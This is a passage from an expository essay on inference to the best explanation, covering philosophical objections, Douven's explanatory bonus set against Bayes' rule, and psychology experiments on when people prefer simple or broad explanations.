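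Another kind of reply changes the rule. Theo Kuipers allows only the comparative conclusion that the best explanation on the list is closer to the truth than the others. Dellsén similarly thinks that in many cases we may infer only that it is more probable than its rivals, which is enough to make it a working hypothesis. A doctor who finds that a child's symptoms fit a torn ligament better than a pulled muscle has good reason to examine the ligament next, even if both diagnoses turn out to be wrong. Comparative conclusions avoid van Fraassen's objection, but people often need stronger ones. Governments cut emissions because they are almost certain that human activity is causing global warming, not merely because it explains the warming better than the other available theories do.

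Alan Musgrave and Lipton keep the stronger conclusion but also require the best explanation to be good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an experimental study by Igor Douven and Patricia Mirabile, who found some evidence that people follow a rule like this in at least some contexts. But nobody has said clearly what counts as good enough. Dellsén also doubts that a threshold would help, because scientists who accepted false theories in the past presumably thought those were good enough too.

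Dellsén proposes that we may accept the best explanation only after a long process of *explanatory consolidation*. As evidence for a hypothesis accumulates, it becomes less plausible that some unknown rival could explain all of it equally well. Repeated failures to think of a better explanation also count in the hypothesis's favour. The Vulcan hypothesis gained little consolidation, because each failed search for the planet counted against it. Newton's theory of gravity is a harder case, because it was consolidated for about two centuries before Einstein replaced it. Dellsén can reply that the process never makes a theory certain, and that Newton's theory is still close to the truth for most purposes. Even so, a long failure to find a better theory is weak evidence for the current one if scientists have been considering the wrong kinds of theory.

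Premise 2 therefore needs a further condition if it is to describe how people *should* reason. If a hypothesis explains the evidence better than its known rivals, we have reason to prefer it to them, but we should accept it only if we also have reason to think that there isn't a better one nobody has thought of yet.

### Why should the world be lovely?

Even when the true explanation is on the list, it may not be the loveliest one. Lipton himself asks why we should suppose that ours is "the loveliest of all possible worlds". He answers that other methods of induction are no better off. David Hume argued that nobody can justify reasoning beyond past observations without already relying on such reasoning. Lipton's answer is a fair reply to someone who doubts all induction, but van Fraassen accepts some induction and can still ask why simplicity, for example, should be a sign of truth.

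Richard Boyd tried to show that inference to the best explanation is trustworthy. Scientific methods rely on accepted theories, and the methods work very well. He argued that the best explanation of their success is that the theories are approximately true. Since scientists mostly reached those theories by inference to the best explanation, he concluded that this kind of inference is reliable. Critics object that Boyd's argument uses the kind of inference it defends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with an imagined community that always infers the *worst* explanation and whose theories keep failing. The worst explanation of these failures is that the community's method is reliable, so its own rule tells it to conclude exactly that.

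A more promising approach is to look at how often such inferences have succeeded. Some philosophers count each success, such as the discovery of Neptune, as evidence that the method is reliable. This argument uses only ordinary induction, so van Fraassen could accept its form. But a fair count would also have to include failures, such as Vulcan and the false theories of heredity.

The results probably also vary by field. Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, thought that simplicity was a useful guide in physics but could be dangerous in biology. Even in physics, Paul Dirac once argued against the simpler view that magnets always have two poles. Quantum mechanics allows magnets with only one, and he thought it would be surprising if none existed. Dellsén concludes that whether a virtue is a sign of truth depends on what we already know about the kind of explanation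 to expect. This seems right, but it means that loveliness is only as good a guide as our expectations. After Neptune was discovered, astronomers had some reason to expect another unseen planet, and that expectation misled them.

### Is it one kind of inference?

Premise 2 is also a claim about how people actually reason, and Norton denies that they have a single method that deserves to be called inference to the best explanation. He thinks everyday examples make the method look more powerful than it is. Nobody seriously doubts what made bootprints in fresh snow, for example, so there are no real rival explanations to compare. In the scientific cases he examines, he finds only a loose two-step pattern. Scientists first show that the rivals either conflict with the evidence or carry an *evidential debt*, an extra assumption for which nobody has evidence. They then assume, often without saying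 so, that nobody could propose anything better.

Philosophers often cite J. J. Thomson's work on cathode rays as a case of inference to the best explanation. In 1897, Thomson concluded that the rays were streams of charged particles, because electric and magnetic forces bent them just as they would bend such particles. But Philipp Lenard had known three years earlier that magnets bend the rays this way, and he still believed that they were waves, because they could cross a vacuum. So Thomson also needed a reason to rule out waves. He argued that a wave bends only if its speed varies from place to place, and that its speed couldn't vary in a uniform magnetic field. This assumption turned out to be wrong, and in 1927 physicists found that electrons, the particles in the rays, also behave like waves. Thomson's inference depended heavily on a specific belief about waves, which he could not have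 derived from a general preference for good explanations.

Newton's theory could explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by positing Vulcan, a planet that had yet to be found. Finding it would have saved Newton's theory and counted against general relativity, which predicts an extra 43 arcseconds of motion per century that Vulcan would already have explained. The loveliness of general relativity's explanation would not have changed this.

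A defender of Harman can reply that avoiding such debts is itself an explanatory virtue. Paul Thagard, for instance, measured a theory's simplicity by how few extra assumptions it needs to explain the facts. But finding evidence for an assumption removes the debt without reducing the number of assumptions, so avoiding debts is not the same as simplicity in Thagard's sense. Norton admits that one could call his two tests a thin account of explanation. If so, he and Harman disagree mainly about how much more explanation involves.

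Lipton argues that scientists use loveliness, the understanding a hypothesis would give, as a guide to how likely it is. The hypotheses they judge likeliest also tend to be the ones that would give the most understanding, which would otherwise look like a coincidence. This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it is unlikely to persuade Norton. Experiments offer a more neutral test, since psychologists can vary how simple or broad an explanation is and see whether people then judge it more probable.

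## Best explanations and probability

If Lipton is right that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, loveliness must either influence the probabilities they put into Bayes' rule or make them adjust the result. Philosophers disagree most about whether adjusting the result can ever be rational.

Suppose Sam, still alone at the table, thinks it equally likely that the rail company has cancelled Nora's train and that the train is running. Sam knows from experience that the company sends an alert on 90% of the evenings when it cancels the train, and on 30% of the evenings when it doesn't. An alert arrives. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cancellation is now

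(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

A cancellation also explains the alert better than a running train does. Some philosophers think this can justify going a little above 0.75.

### A bonus for the best explanation

Van Fraassen sketched a rule of this kind in 1989 in order to reject it. Igor Douven has since made the rule precise and defended it for some situations. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, sets it out while arguing against it. For each hypothesis, we multiply its prior probability by the probability it gives the evidence, as usual. We then add a fixed bonus to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

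new P(H) = (P(E | H) × P(H) + bonus for H) / (the same quantity summed over all the hypotheses).

Hypotheses that tie for best share the bonus. If the bonus is zero, this is just Bayes' rule. With a bonus of 0.1, Sam's probability for a cancellation becomes

(0.45 + 0.1) / (0.60 + 0.1) = 0.55 / 0.70 ≈ 0.79.

If no alert had come, the running train would have been the better explanation and received the bonus. The probability of a cancellation would then have fallen to 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10, while Bayes' rule gives 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125.

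### Bets that lose for certain

Van Fraassen's objection is that anyone who plans to use such a rule will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument comes from David Lewis, who taught it to Princeton students in the 1970s but published it only in 1999. It assumes that people regard a bet as fair when its price matches their probabilities. Suppose Priya knows no more about the trains than Sam does, but she knows that Sam uses the bonus. She proposes three bets:

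- Before Sam checks the phone, Sam sells her a ticket for £75 that pays £100 if the company has cancelled the train. If there is no alert, they call off the sale.
- Also before checking, Sam pays £2.14 for a ticket that pays £3.57 if there is an alert.
- If there is an alert, Sam buys a ticket from her for £78.57 that pays £100 if the company has cancelled the train.

Each price is fair by Sam's probabilities at the time, which are 0.75 for a cancellation given an alert, 0.6 for an alert, and 0.7857 for a cancellation once the alert has come. If there is an alert, the payouts on the two £100 tickets cancel out. Sam has lost £3.57 on the tickets and won £1.43 on the alert, for a total loss of £2.14. If there is no alert, Sam still loses £2.14. Lewis proved that someone can construct bets like these against any rule that departs from Bayes' rule, but not against Bayes' rule itself.

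Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, reply that the loss comes from combining the bonus with particular rules about which bets to accept. Sam could foresee the loss and refuse the last bet. Pettigrew answers that refusing would go against Sam's own probabilities. If Priya lowers the price by a few pence, then at a probability of 0.7857 the ticket is worth more than it costs, whatever Sam has already sold.

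Douven also pointed out in 1999 that some other prior always leads, by Bayes' rule, to the same final probabilities as the bonus does. Someone who starts from that prior is safe from Priya. But Pettigrew shows with an urn example that this can require people to disregard chances they know. Sam, for instance, would need a prior of 0.55 to reach 0.79 after an alert by Bayes' rule, but about 0.44 to reach 0.10 after no alert. No single prior gives both results unless Sam stops believing the figures of 90% and 30%.

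Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms made a more promising reply in the early 1990s, arguing that a loss in one respect can be worth a gain in another. Few people meet someone like Priya. Douven and Schupbach suggest that using the bonus may let a scientist publish a correct result sooner or a trader buy sooner.

Pettigrew agrees that the risk of a guaranteed loss doesn't make a rule irrational by itself, but relies on a stronger result that Brown published in 1976. By your present probabilities, Bayes' rule will lead you to choose at least as well on average as any other rule, whatever decision you face after the evidence comes in. For instance, if someone offers Sam a £100 cancellation ticket for £77 after the alert, the bonus makes Sam value it at more than £77. But by the probabilities Sam started with, buying such a ticket after the alert loses £2 on average.

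### Speed and accuracy

Douven's case for the bonus rests mainly on computer simulations. In the basic version, a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is one of eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Two simulated reasoners start with all eleven equally probable. After each toss, one updates by Bayes' rule and the other adds the bonus, which goes to the bias that makes the tosses so far most probable. Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each bias and recorded when each reasoner first gave the true bias a probability above 0.9. For every bias, the toss at which this was most likely to happen came earlier with the bonus. The same was true when the probability also had to stay above 0.9 for the rest of the sequence.

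The reasoners who used the bonus typically found the bias sooner but also erred more often, according to a review of Douven's book *The Art of Abduction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Pettigrew doubts that this measure of speed is very informative, because some terrible rules do well on it. For example, someone could wait for ten tosses, become certain that the bias equals the share of heads so far, and never change their mind. This person would find the true bias at the tenth toss, if at all.

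Douven also compared accuracy, using sequences of 1,000 tosses and the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between a person's probabilities and the truth (counting true as 1 and false as 0). He checked the scores five times, first after 100 tosses. For every bias and at every check, the reasoner with the bonus was more likely to be the more accurate one. But it was usually only slightly more accurate, while Bayes' rule was much more accurate when it did better, so Bayes' rule was more accurate on average.

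Sam's numbers show how both can be true. These are the squared errors in Sam's probability for a cancellation after an alert:

| | Train cancelled (75% of such evenings) | Train running (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (0.750) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| With the bonus (0.786) | 0.0459 | 0.6173 | 0.1888 |

The bonus makes Sam more accurate on three evenings out of four, but on the fourth it adds more error than it removes on the other three combined.

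Douven (2020) argues in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* that the right balance between learning quickly and learning accurately depends on the situation. People can adjust the size of the bonus to fit the situation, whereas Bayes' rule has nothing to adjust. Pettigrew replies that it makes little sense to count how often a rule does better and ignore by how much. By that standard, a drug with a two-in-three chance of helping slightly and a one-in-three chance of doing terrible harm would be better than nothing, because it helps in most cases. Bayes' rule also still has the best expected accuracy if we give more weight to accuracy in the early stages.

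"Expected" here means expected under the reasoner's own prior, so a bonus can do better in a world that the prior describes badly. If most coins were heavily biased, someone who started out treating all biases as equally likely would probably gain from the bonus. But someone who knows that most coins are heavily biased can include this in the prior and then follow Bayes' rule.

In *Inference to the best explanation in uncertain evidential situations*, Trpin and Pellert (2019) simulated reasoners who were only partly sure how a coin had landed. Reasoners who gave extra probability to the best explanation assigned a high probability to the coin's true bias more often, and considerably faster, than those who used the usual extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence. They were also more accurate in general.

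In 2017 Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated groups whose members updated on their own evidence and then averaged their probabilities with those of members who roughly agreed with them. For nine of the eleven hypotheses, some version that gave the best explanation a bonus ended with a lower average error than any version that used Bayes' rule. Pettigrew objects that averaging is not Bayesian, so the supposedly Bayesian groups followed Bayes' rule in only one of the two steps. A thorough Bayesian would treat the other members' probabilities as evidence of what they had seen.

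A more basic problem is that the simulations may not be about explanation. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that no bias is simpler than another, or broader, or more in line with background knowledge. The hypotheses differ only in how well they fit the tosses, which Bayes' rule already takes into account. The reviewer suspects that adding the bonus amounts to following Bayes' rule and settling for a probability below 0.9. This may not be exactly right, since each bonus carries over into the next update and the effects build up. Still, the simulations seem to bear more on when to stop collecting evidence than on whether simple or broad hypotheses are more likely to be true.

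### Explanatory virtues within Bayes' rule

Many philosophers who want to keep both Bayes' rule and inference to the best explanation reject the bonus. Samir Okasha and Lipton hold that explanatory considerations instead help people choose the probabilities they put into the rule.

Pettigrew illustrates this with a childhood evening at a friend's house. The two boys had seen that the bathroom was empty. From the kitchen they saw a shadow go past towards the bathroom and come back, and then a second shadow come out. Pettigrew concluded that they had failed to notice the friend's mother going in. The friend concluded that it was a ghost, and still believes this. Bayes' rule can accommodate their disagreement, which may have been about how probable ghosts are to begin with, or about how probable such a shadow would be if there were ghosts.

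How well this works depends on the virtue, as Cabrera shows in his overview of the debate. A hypothesis that fits our background knowledge has a high prior. Simplicity, in the sense of needing few extra assumptions, also tends to raise a hypothesis's probability, because adding an assumption can never make a theory more probable and usually makes it less so. But precision, breadth and detail about mechanisms also add claims, so they tend to make a hypothesis less probable. "The company cancelled the train because a signal failed at the junction" is a better explanation of Nora's absence than "the company cancelled the train", but it can't be more probable.

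Van Fraassen thinks this is a general problem, since in his view a better explanation must be more informative and so has more ways of being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is obvious only when one theory extends another. Einstein's special theory of relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether make the same predictions. Most physicists and philosophers consider Einstein's the better explanation, but it isn't clear in what sense it has more ways of being false.

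Lipton's view faces another difficulty, according to the encyclopedia. On the standard Bayesian view, all sets of priors that obey the laws of probability are equally rational. Someone might already give the best explanations the highest priors, for no particular reason. If we advise this person to let explanatory considerations guide their priors, it is unclear what they should change. Jonathan Weisberg answers that some priors are objectively better than others and that explanatory virtues help determine which, though he admits that he hasn't worked out how.

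Okasha and Lipton also suggest, more modestly, that people use explanatory considerations as a rule of thumb when they would otherwise have to guess the probabilities. This seems more plausible as an account of ordinary reasoning. Without the figures of 90% and 30%, Sam might well judge how probable the alert was by asking how well a cancellation would explain it.

Leah Henderson, by contrast, thinks we don't need to add the virtues to Bayes' rule, because a preference for them emerges from it. The best-known example is the *Bayesian Occam's razor*. Lombrozo describes it in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* as a boost for inflexible hypotheses, which spread their probability over fewer possibilities.

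Suppose we toss a coin ten times and get six heads. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The other is that it has some bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally probable. With a bias of 0.6, six heads would have a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for a fair coin, so the flexible hypothesis can fit the result better. But it could have fitted any other result too. It gives each number of heads from 0 to 10 the same probability, 1/11 or about 0.09. If we start with the two hypotheses at 0.5 each, the fair coin ends up at

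0.205 / (0.205 + 0.091) ≈ 0.69.

With nine heads, the probability would have dropped to about 0.10. An inflexible hypothesis gains support when its predictions succeed because they could more easily have been wrong. Similarly, Asaph Hall could have adjusted his exponent for gravity to fit many different motions of Mercury, whereas general relativity allowed only one.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, try to find a place in Bayes' rule for several virtues at once. They take its logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition, and split it into separate terms. For a hypothesis H and facts e₁, e₂, … eₙ,

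log P(H | all the facts) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + theoretical values + context + a constant,

where

descriptiveness = log P(e₁ | H) + log P(e₂ | H) + … + log P(eₙ | H)

co-explanation = log [P(all the facts | H) / (P(e₁ | H) × P(e₂ | H) × … × P(eₙ | H))].

Descriptiveness measures how well the hypothesis predicts each fact by itself, and co-explanation measures how well it predicts that the facts occur together. Suppose Nora and another guest are both missing. If trains are unreliable tonight, each guest has a 0.5 probability of being late, and the probability that both are late is 0.45 because they depend on the same train. If each is separately busy at work, the probability is 0.6 for each and 0.36 for both. The work hypothesis is more descriptive, but the train hypothesis has more co-explanation, because 0.45 is 1.8 times 0.5 × 0.5, while 0.36 equals 0.6 × 0.6. Overall, the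 train hypothesis predicts the two absences better.

The theoretical values, which include simplicity, *power* and *unification*, don't depend on what has happened. Power is the descriptiveness we should expect if the hypothesis is true, and unification is the co-explanation we should expect if it is true. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists give too much weight to co-explanation and too little to simplicity, connecting everything they see only by adding many hidden links.

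This decomposition shows that someone who cares about several virtues can still be following Bayes' rule if they give each the right weight, but it doesn't show that people do so. The split between descriptiveness and co-explanation depends on how we describe the facts. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that if doctors recorded temperature minus blood oxygen instead of each separately, an explanation of a patient's readings could become more descriptive and less co-explanatory, while the sum of the two stayed the same.

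### Is being explanatory evidence?

William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that once we have the data, learning that a hypothesis would explain them gives us no further reason to believe it. Let O be an observation and let X be the claim that if H and O were both true, H would explain O. Roche and Sober hold that

P(H | O and X) = P(H | O).

Suppose Sam's records show that the company cancelled the train on 75% of past evenings with an alert. Sam then learns that a cancellation triggers the alert automatically, so a cancellation would explain the alert. The probability of a cancellation is still 0.75. It would also be 0.75 if Sam had instead learned that a failed signal triggers the alert and separately leads to the cancellation, even though the cancellation then wouldn't explain the alert. Similarly, people can use a falling barometer to predict a storm without thinking that either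 explains the other.

Kevin McCain and Ted Poston reply that Roche and Sober's argument overlooks how firmly the evidence supports a probability. Two people may both put the probability of a cancellation tonight at 0.75, but the one who also knows why alerts and cancellations go together has less reason to change that estimate after a few false alarms. Roche and Sober can answer that knowing why affects how people should respond to later evidence, but not the probability of a cancellation tonight.

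Nevin Climenhaga's reply goes further, arguing that an observation raises the probability of a hypothesis only if there is some explanatory connection between them. If alerts and cancellations had coincided by chance, Sam's records would be no guide to tonight. This seems right, but the connection could be a common cause, such as the failed signal, so H needn't explain O.

Roche and Sober's argument is strongest when we already know how often the hypothesis and the observation go together, but people often don't know this. If Sam had no records, learning that cancellations trigger alerts would be a good reason to raise P(alert | cancellation), and therefore to take the alert as a sign of a cancellation. Okasha and Lipton give explanation this role. Roche and Sober's argument does count against Douven's bonus, though, because he adds it even when all the relevant probabilities are known.

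### Explanatory power and the two urns

Some philosophers have tried to measure how well a hypothesis explains the evidence using probabilities alone. Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed this measure in 2011:

explanatory power = (P(H | E) − P(H | not E)) / (P(H | E) + P(H | not E)).

It runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 if the evidence makes no difference to the hypothesis. For Sam, the probability of a cancellation is 0.75 with an alert and 0.125 without one, so the explanatory power of a cancellation is

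(0.75 − 0.125) / (0.75 + 0.125) ≈ 0.71.

The hypothesis that the train is running scores about −0.56. A hypothesis can have a high score and still be improbable. If the prior probability of a cancellation were lower, at 0.1, a cancellation would score 0.88 but have a probability of only 0.25 after the alert. The measure therefore partly preserves Lipton's distinction between lovely and likely explanations, although it leaves out most of what he meant by understanding.

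Schupbach tested several such measures with the two urns described earlier, urn A with 30 black balls out of 40 and urn B with 15. He interviewed 26 participants one at a time, and they didn't know which urn the coin toss had selected. The experimenter drew ten balls without putting any back and lined them up. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the balls so far, on a scale from "extremely poor explanation" to "extremely good explanation". They also said how likely it was that the balls came from urn A. Several measures predicted the explanation ratings well, and Schupbach and Sprenger's did slightly better than the others.

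Douven and Schupbach then used the same data to predict how likely participants thought urn A was. The correct probabilities, calculated by Bayes' rule, accounted for 83% of the variation in their answers. Adding the two explanation ratings raised this to 90%. The model with the ratings also did better by more than 120 points on a statistical score that penalises extra variables, where a gap of 10 leaves the worse model with almost no support. Participants' explanation ratings therefore helped to predict their beliefs, even though participants had all the information they needed to use Bayes' rule.

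It is less clear that judging explanations *caused* them to depart from the rule. Someone who misjudges how strongly four black balls favour urn A will probably make the same mistake in both answers. Douven and Schupbach partly avoided this problem in another analysis by replacing the ratings with calculated explanatory power. The improvement was much smaller, from 83% to between 84% and 86%, depending on the measure. Since these measures are all calculated from probabilities, adding them may have helped only because people's answers don't rise in a straight line with the correct probabilities.

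Douven later found that the participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate, which suggests that doing so wasn't simply a bias. People in such tasks often change their minds too little in response to evidence, so favouring the better explanation may have brought them closer to the answers given by Bayes' rule.

The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also questions what the ratings measured, because nobody asked participants why they thought one urn was a better explanation. They may just have been reporting which urn seemed more plausible. As with the coins, neither urn was a simpler or broader explanation, so the experiment couldn't show whether simplicity or breadth affects what people believe.

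## What people count as a good explanation

Premise 3 holds that people prefer simple or broad explanations. To test this, psychologists have to offer hypotheses that differ in simplicity or breadth. Schupbach's two urns differed in neither. Psychologists also have to control how probable each hypothesis is, because simple explanations are often more probable.

In an early test in 1993, Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall asked participants to read about Cheryl, who has felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. She might be pregnant, or she might have mononucleosis, have stopped exercising and have a stomach virus. Participants rated pregnancy as the better and more probable explanation. When they heard only about the upset stomach, they tended to prefer the virus. Pregnancy became more attractive when it accounted for more facts, as we would expect if people value breadth.

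But participants may have been responding only to probability. If each of the four conditions had a probability of 1 in 10, and the last three were independent, all three together would have a probability of 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for the first alone. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, checked this using the probability estimates that Read and Marcus-Newhall had collected from participants for each assumption. In every story, the product of the estimates for the complex explanation was lower than the estimate for the simple one.

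### One disease or two

In Lombrozo's experiments, participants chose the most satisfying explanation for the symptoms of an alien called Treda, who has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels, a Humel infection always causes purple spots, and nothing else is known to cause either symptom. When participants didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome.

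Two common diseases can be just as probable as one rare one, though. Suppose 1 alien in 100 has Tritchet's syndrome, while 1 in 10 has Morad's disease and, independently, 1 in 10 has a Humel infection. Then

P(one disease) = 0.01

P(two diseases) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Both explanations guarantee both symptoms, so the symptoms don't favour either. If the two diseases were twice as common, at 2 in 10 each, having both would be four times as probable as having Tritchet's syndrome.

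In the main experiment, 144 students each saw one of eight sets of frequencies. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50 aliens out of 750, and the other two diseases ranged from equally rare to very common. At the extreme, they affected 610 and 620 aliens, so the pair had a probability of about 0.67, compared with 0.07 for Tritchet's syndrome. In a follow-up, 108 people saw pictures of individual aliens testing positive or negative, instead of numbers. These are the percentages who chose the single disease:

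| Probability of two diseases compared with one | Saw numbers | Saw individual aliens |
|---|---|---|
| One fifteenth | 94% | 96% |
| Slightly higher | 89% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 67% | 56% |
| Ten times as high | 39% | 41% |

A majority chose two diseases only when the pair was ten times as probable as the single disease. Lombrozo nevertheless estimates the bias at only about a factor of four, meaning that the students who saw numbers, as a group, answered roughly as if the single disease had started out four times as probable as its frequency implied. When the pair was twice as probable, for example, this would raise the odds of the single disease from 1:2 to 4:2, a probability of 67%.

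This estimate treats the percentage of people who choose an explanation as the probability that each person assigns to it. But a person who always picks the more probable explanation would switch completely as soon as the other one became more probable. The same percentages could come from a mixture of people who did the multiplication and people who ignored the frequencies. About 12% of the students also seem to have misread the story, for instance by assuming that a disease prevents any symptom it doesn't cause, but leaving them out barely changed the estimate.

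Many participants thought the simple explanation was more probable. About half of the students gave probability as their reason, whichever explanation they had chosen. Choosing the simple explanation was also associated with misremembering how common the single disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable as the single disease, participants who had seen individual aliens and still chose the single disease recalled, on average, that it affected 19% of the aliens. Those who chose the pair recalled 8%, close to the true figure of just under 7%.

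In the last experiment, Lombrozo also told some participants how many aliens had both diseases. The pair was one and a half times as probable as the single disease, Tritchet's syndrome. Only 17% of these participants chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds in the main experiment. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a smaller effect, with 46% choosing the single disease. Those who did were more likely than the others to get a separate probability problem wrong. People therefore seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they would otherwise have to work out the probabilities themselves.

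### Children and coloured chips

*Occam's Rattle* (Bonawitz and Lombrozo, 2012) adapted the task for children aged about four to six. A red chip made a toy light up, a green chip made its fan spin, and a blue chip did both. The experimenter knocked over a bag of chips next to the toy, pretending it was an accident, and both the light and the fan came on. She said that one or two chips might have fallen into the toy, and asked the child which chip or chips had.

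When the bag held one blue chip, three red and three green, a result that included the blue chip was exactly as probable as a red and a green. Of 16 children, eight said that a blue chip had fallen in and only one said a red and a green. The rest mostly gave other combinations. With 18 red and 18 green chips instead, a red and a green became six times as probable, and ten of 16 children gave that answer, while five still said a blue chip.

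The preference in the first group was stronger than these odds suggest, because Bonawitz and Lombrozo counted every result that included the blue chip, such as blue and red, in favour of the simple explanation. A blue chip by itself was only a third as probable as a red and a green.

A second experiment gave similar results with a mechanical claw that picked up one or two chips equally often, and with colours that didn't match the parts of the toy. Adults who did the first task, by contrast, mostly answered "a red and a green" in every condition. They may have found the probabilities easier to judge in this task than in the story about Treda, which would fit Lombrozo's last experiment.

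### Causes that need no further cause

So far, the simpler explanation has been the one with fewer causes. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), asked whether people count all the causes in an explanation or only those it leaves unexplained. Suppose a man is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. One explanation is that depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite, and another is that they arose separately. The first has three causes, but only the depression is unexplained. The second has two causes, both unexplained.

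In four experiments, people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, and the total number of causes had no detectable effect. As with Treda, evidence that the other explanation was more probable weakened this preference but did not remove it.

Counting unexplained causes is a sensible way to estimate probability. Suppose 5% of people have depression that always leads to both insomnia and a poor appetite, while 10% get insomnia for some other reason and, independently, 10% lose their appetite for some other reason. The explanation that begins with depression has a prior probability of 0.05, while the one with two separate causes has a prior probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Including insomnia and poor appetite as extra causes in the first explanation doesn't lower its probability, because the depression guarantees them. This also helps explain why people like stories with several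 steps, as long as each step leads to the next.

### When people prefer more causes

People often prefer everyday explanations that give more causes, including more causes that are themselves unexplained. In one study, 235 American adults rated answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They gave higher ratings to answers with more independent causes, even when the analysis allowed for how much each answer seemed to explain.

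In a more controlled test, 90 people read explanations of six facts, such as the growth of China's population despite its one-child policy. For each fact, some people read one explanation, some read another that gave different causes, and some read both joined together. The joined text was rated higher than the average of its two parts for all six facts, but significantly higher than the higher-rated part for only three.

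Unlike Lombrozo's participants, these people didn't have to decide which causes were real, and probably took for granted that all of them were. If longer lives and exemptions from the policy both helped China's population to grow, an answer that includes both is more complete. The two explanations of Treda's symptoms were alternatives, because either was enough to account for them. So preferring more causes in this task may be compatible with preferring fewer in Lombrozo's, though it does conflict with the claim that people simply like short lists of causes.

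Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, found opposing preferences for simplicity and complexity within a single problem. Suppose a patient is sneezing and has a stomach ache. A cold is the simpler explanation and is common, but it doesn't usually cause both symptoms. Having both an allergy and a stomach virus is rarer but fits the symptoms better. The researchers suggest that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation is probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence.

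To test this, they told participants that one disease "can cause" two symptoms in elves, and that two other diseases can each cause one of those symptoms. Participants thought a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have only the single disease than the pair (−2.19 on a scale from −5 for the single disease to 5 for the pair). But they thought an elf with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms than an elf with the single disease (1.41), although they had no information about how reliably any of the diseases caused its symptoms.

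If complexity matters because it suggests a better fit, it should matter less when every disease always causes its symptoms, since both explanations then fit perfectly. Participants did prefer the single disease more strongly in that case (−3.81 on the same scale) than when the diseases only often caused their symptoms (between −2.48 and −3.00). Johnson and colleagues had chosen the percentages in the latter versions so that both explanations still fitted about equally well.

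In an experiment with 390 people, the preference for a single cause was strongest for physical systems, such as ultraviolet waves, and weakest for social ones, such as volleyball teams. When causes always produced their effects, the scores were −2.76 for physical systems and −1.81 for social ones, with more negative scores showing a stronger preference. People expect social events to have more causes, which is probably reasonable.

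The claim about fit is less secure. *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) asked 233 adults for similar estimates, and they thought the *simple* explanation fitted better. On average, they gave an alien with the single disease an 81% chance of having both symptoms, compared with 66% for an alien with the pair. A supplementary study reproduced both this result and its opposite, and suggested that the wording had led people to make different assumptions about whether the symptoms occur independently. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, which tested 544 adults, found that the preference for simple explanations depended on how the causes and effects were connected. It was strong when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single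 effect, and reversed in a third arrangement.

Experiments can therefore measure people's preferences among explanations, as premise 3 says, but people don't seem to have a general preference for simplicity that any one experiment could reveal. A designer who concluded from the Treda experiment that users want one cause per explanation might find that they prefer several when they already accept all the causes and want to know how they add up.

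### Predictions nobody has checked

People also tend to prefer the narrower of two explanations when they don't know whether the extra effect predicted by the broader one occurred. Sangeet Khemlani, Abigail Sussman and Daniel Oppenheimer reported this tendency in 2011, and psychologists call it the *latent scope bias*. Suppose a boiler has stopped, and either of two equally common faults would have stopped it. The second fault would also have turned on a warning light in the cellar, but nobody has checked the light. People would probably favour the first fault as the explanation.

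By Bayes' rule, neither fault should be favoured. If each has a prior probability p and always stops the boiler, the probability of the second fault is

(1 × p) / (1 × p + 1 × p) = 1/2.

The warning light doesn't appear in this calculation because nobody knows whether it is on. If someone finds it on, the second fault becomes certain, as long as nothing else turns the light on. If they find it off, they can rule that fault out.

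*Cognition as Sense-Making* (Johnson, 2017) compares five accounts of the bias and argues that people guess at the missing evidence. Someone who guesses that the light is off will then count that guess as evidence against the second fault. It makes sense for people to ask what they would find in the cellar, because looking there would settle the question, but their mistake is to treat a guess as an observation.

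In ordinary conversation, the guess may often be right. A patient who tells a doctor about a sore throat would usually also mention a bright red rash if they had one, so a patient who doesn't mention one probably doesn't have one. People may carry this assumption over to experiments in which the evidence is unknown.

The bias also suggests another reading of Cheryl's case. When participants knew about all three of her symptoms, pregnancy had the advantage of explaining them all. When they knew only about her upset stomach, pregnancy also predicted tiredness and weight gain that nobody had mentioned, which could have counted against it, although participants may simply have thought that viruses are a more common cause of upset stomachs. Philosophers who list breadth as an explanatory virtue usually mean the range of known facts a theory covers. Ordinary people seem to value that too, but to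 distrust explanations that also predict things they don't know to be true.

### What drives the preference for simplicity

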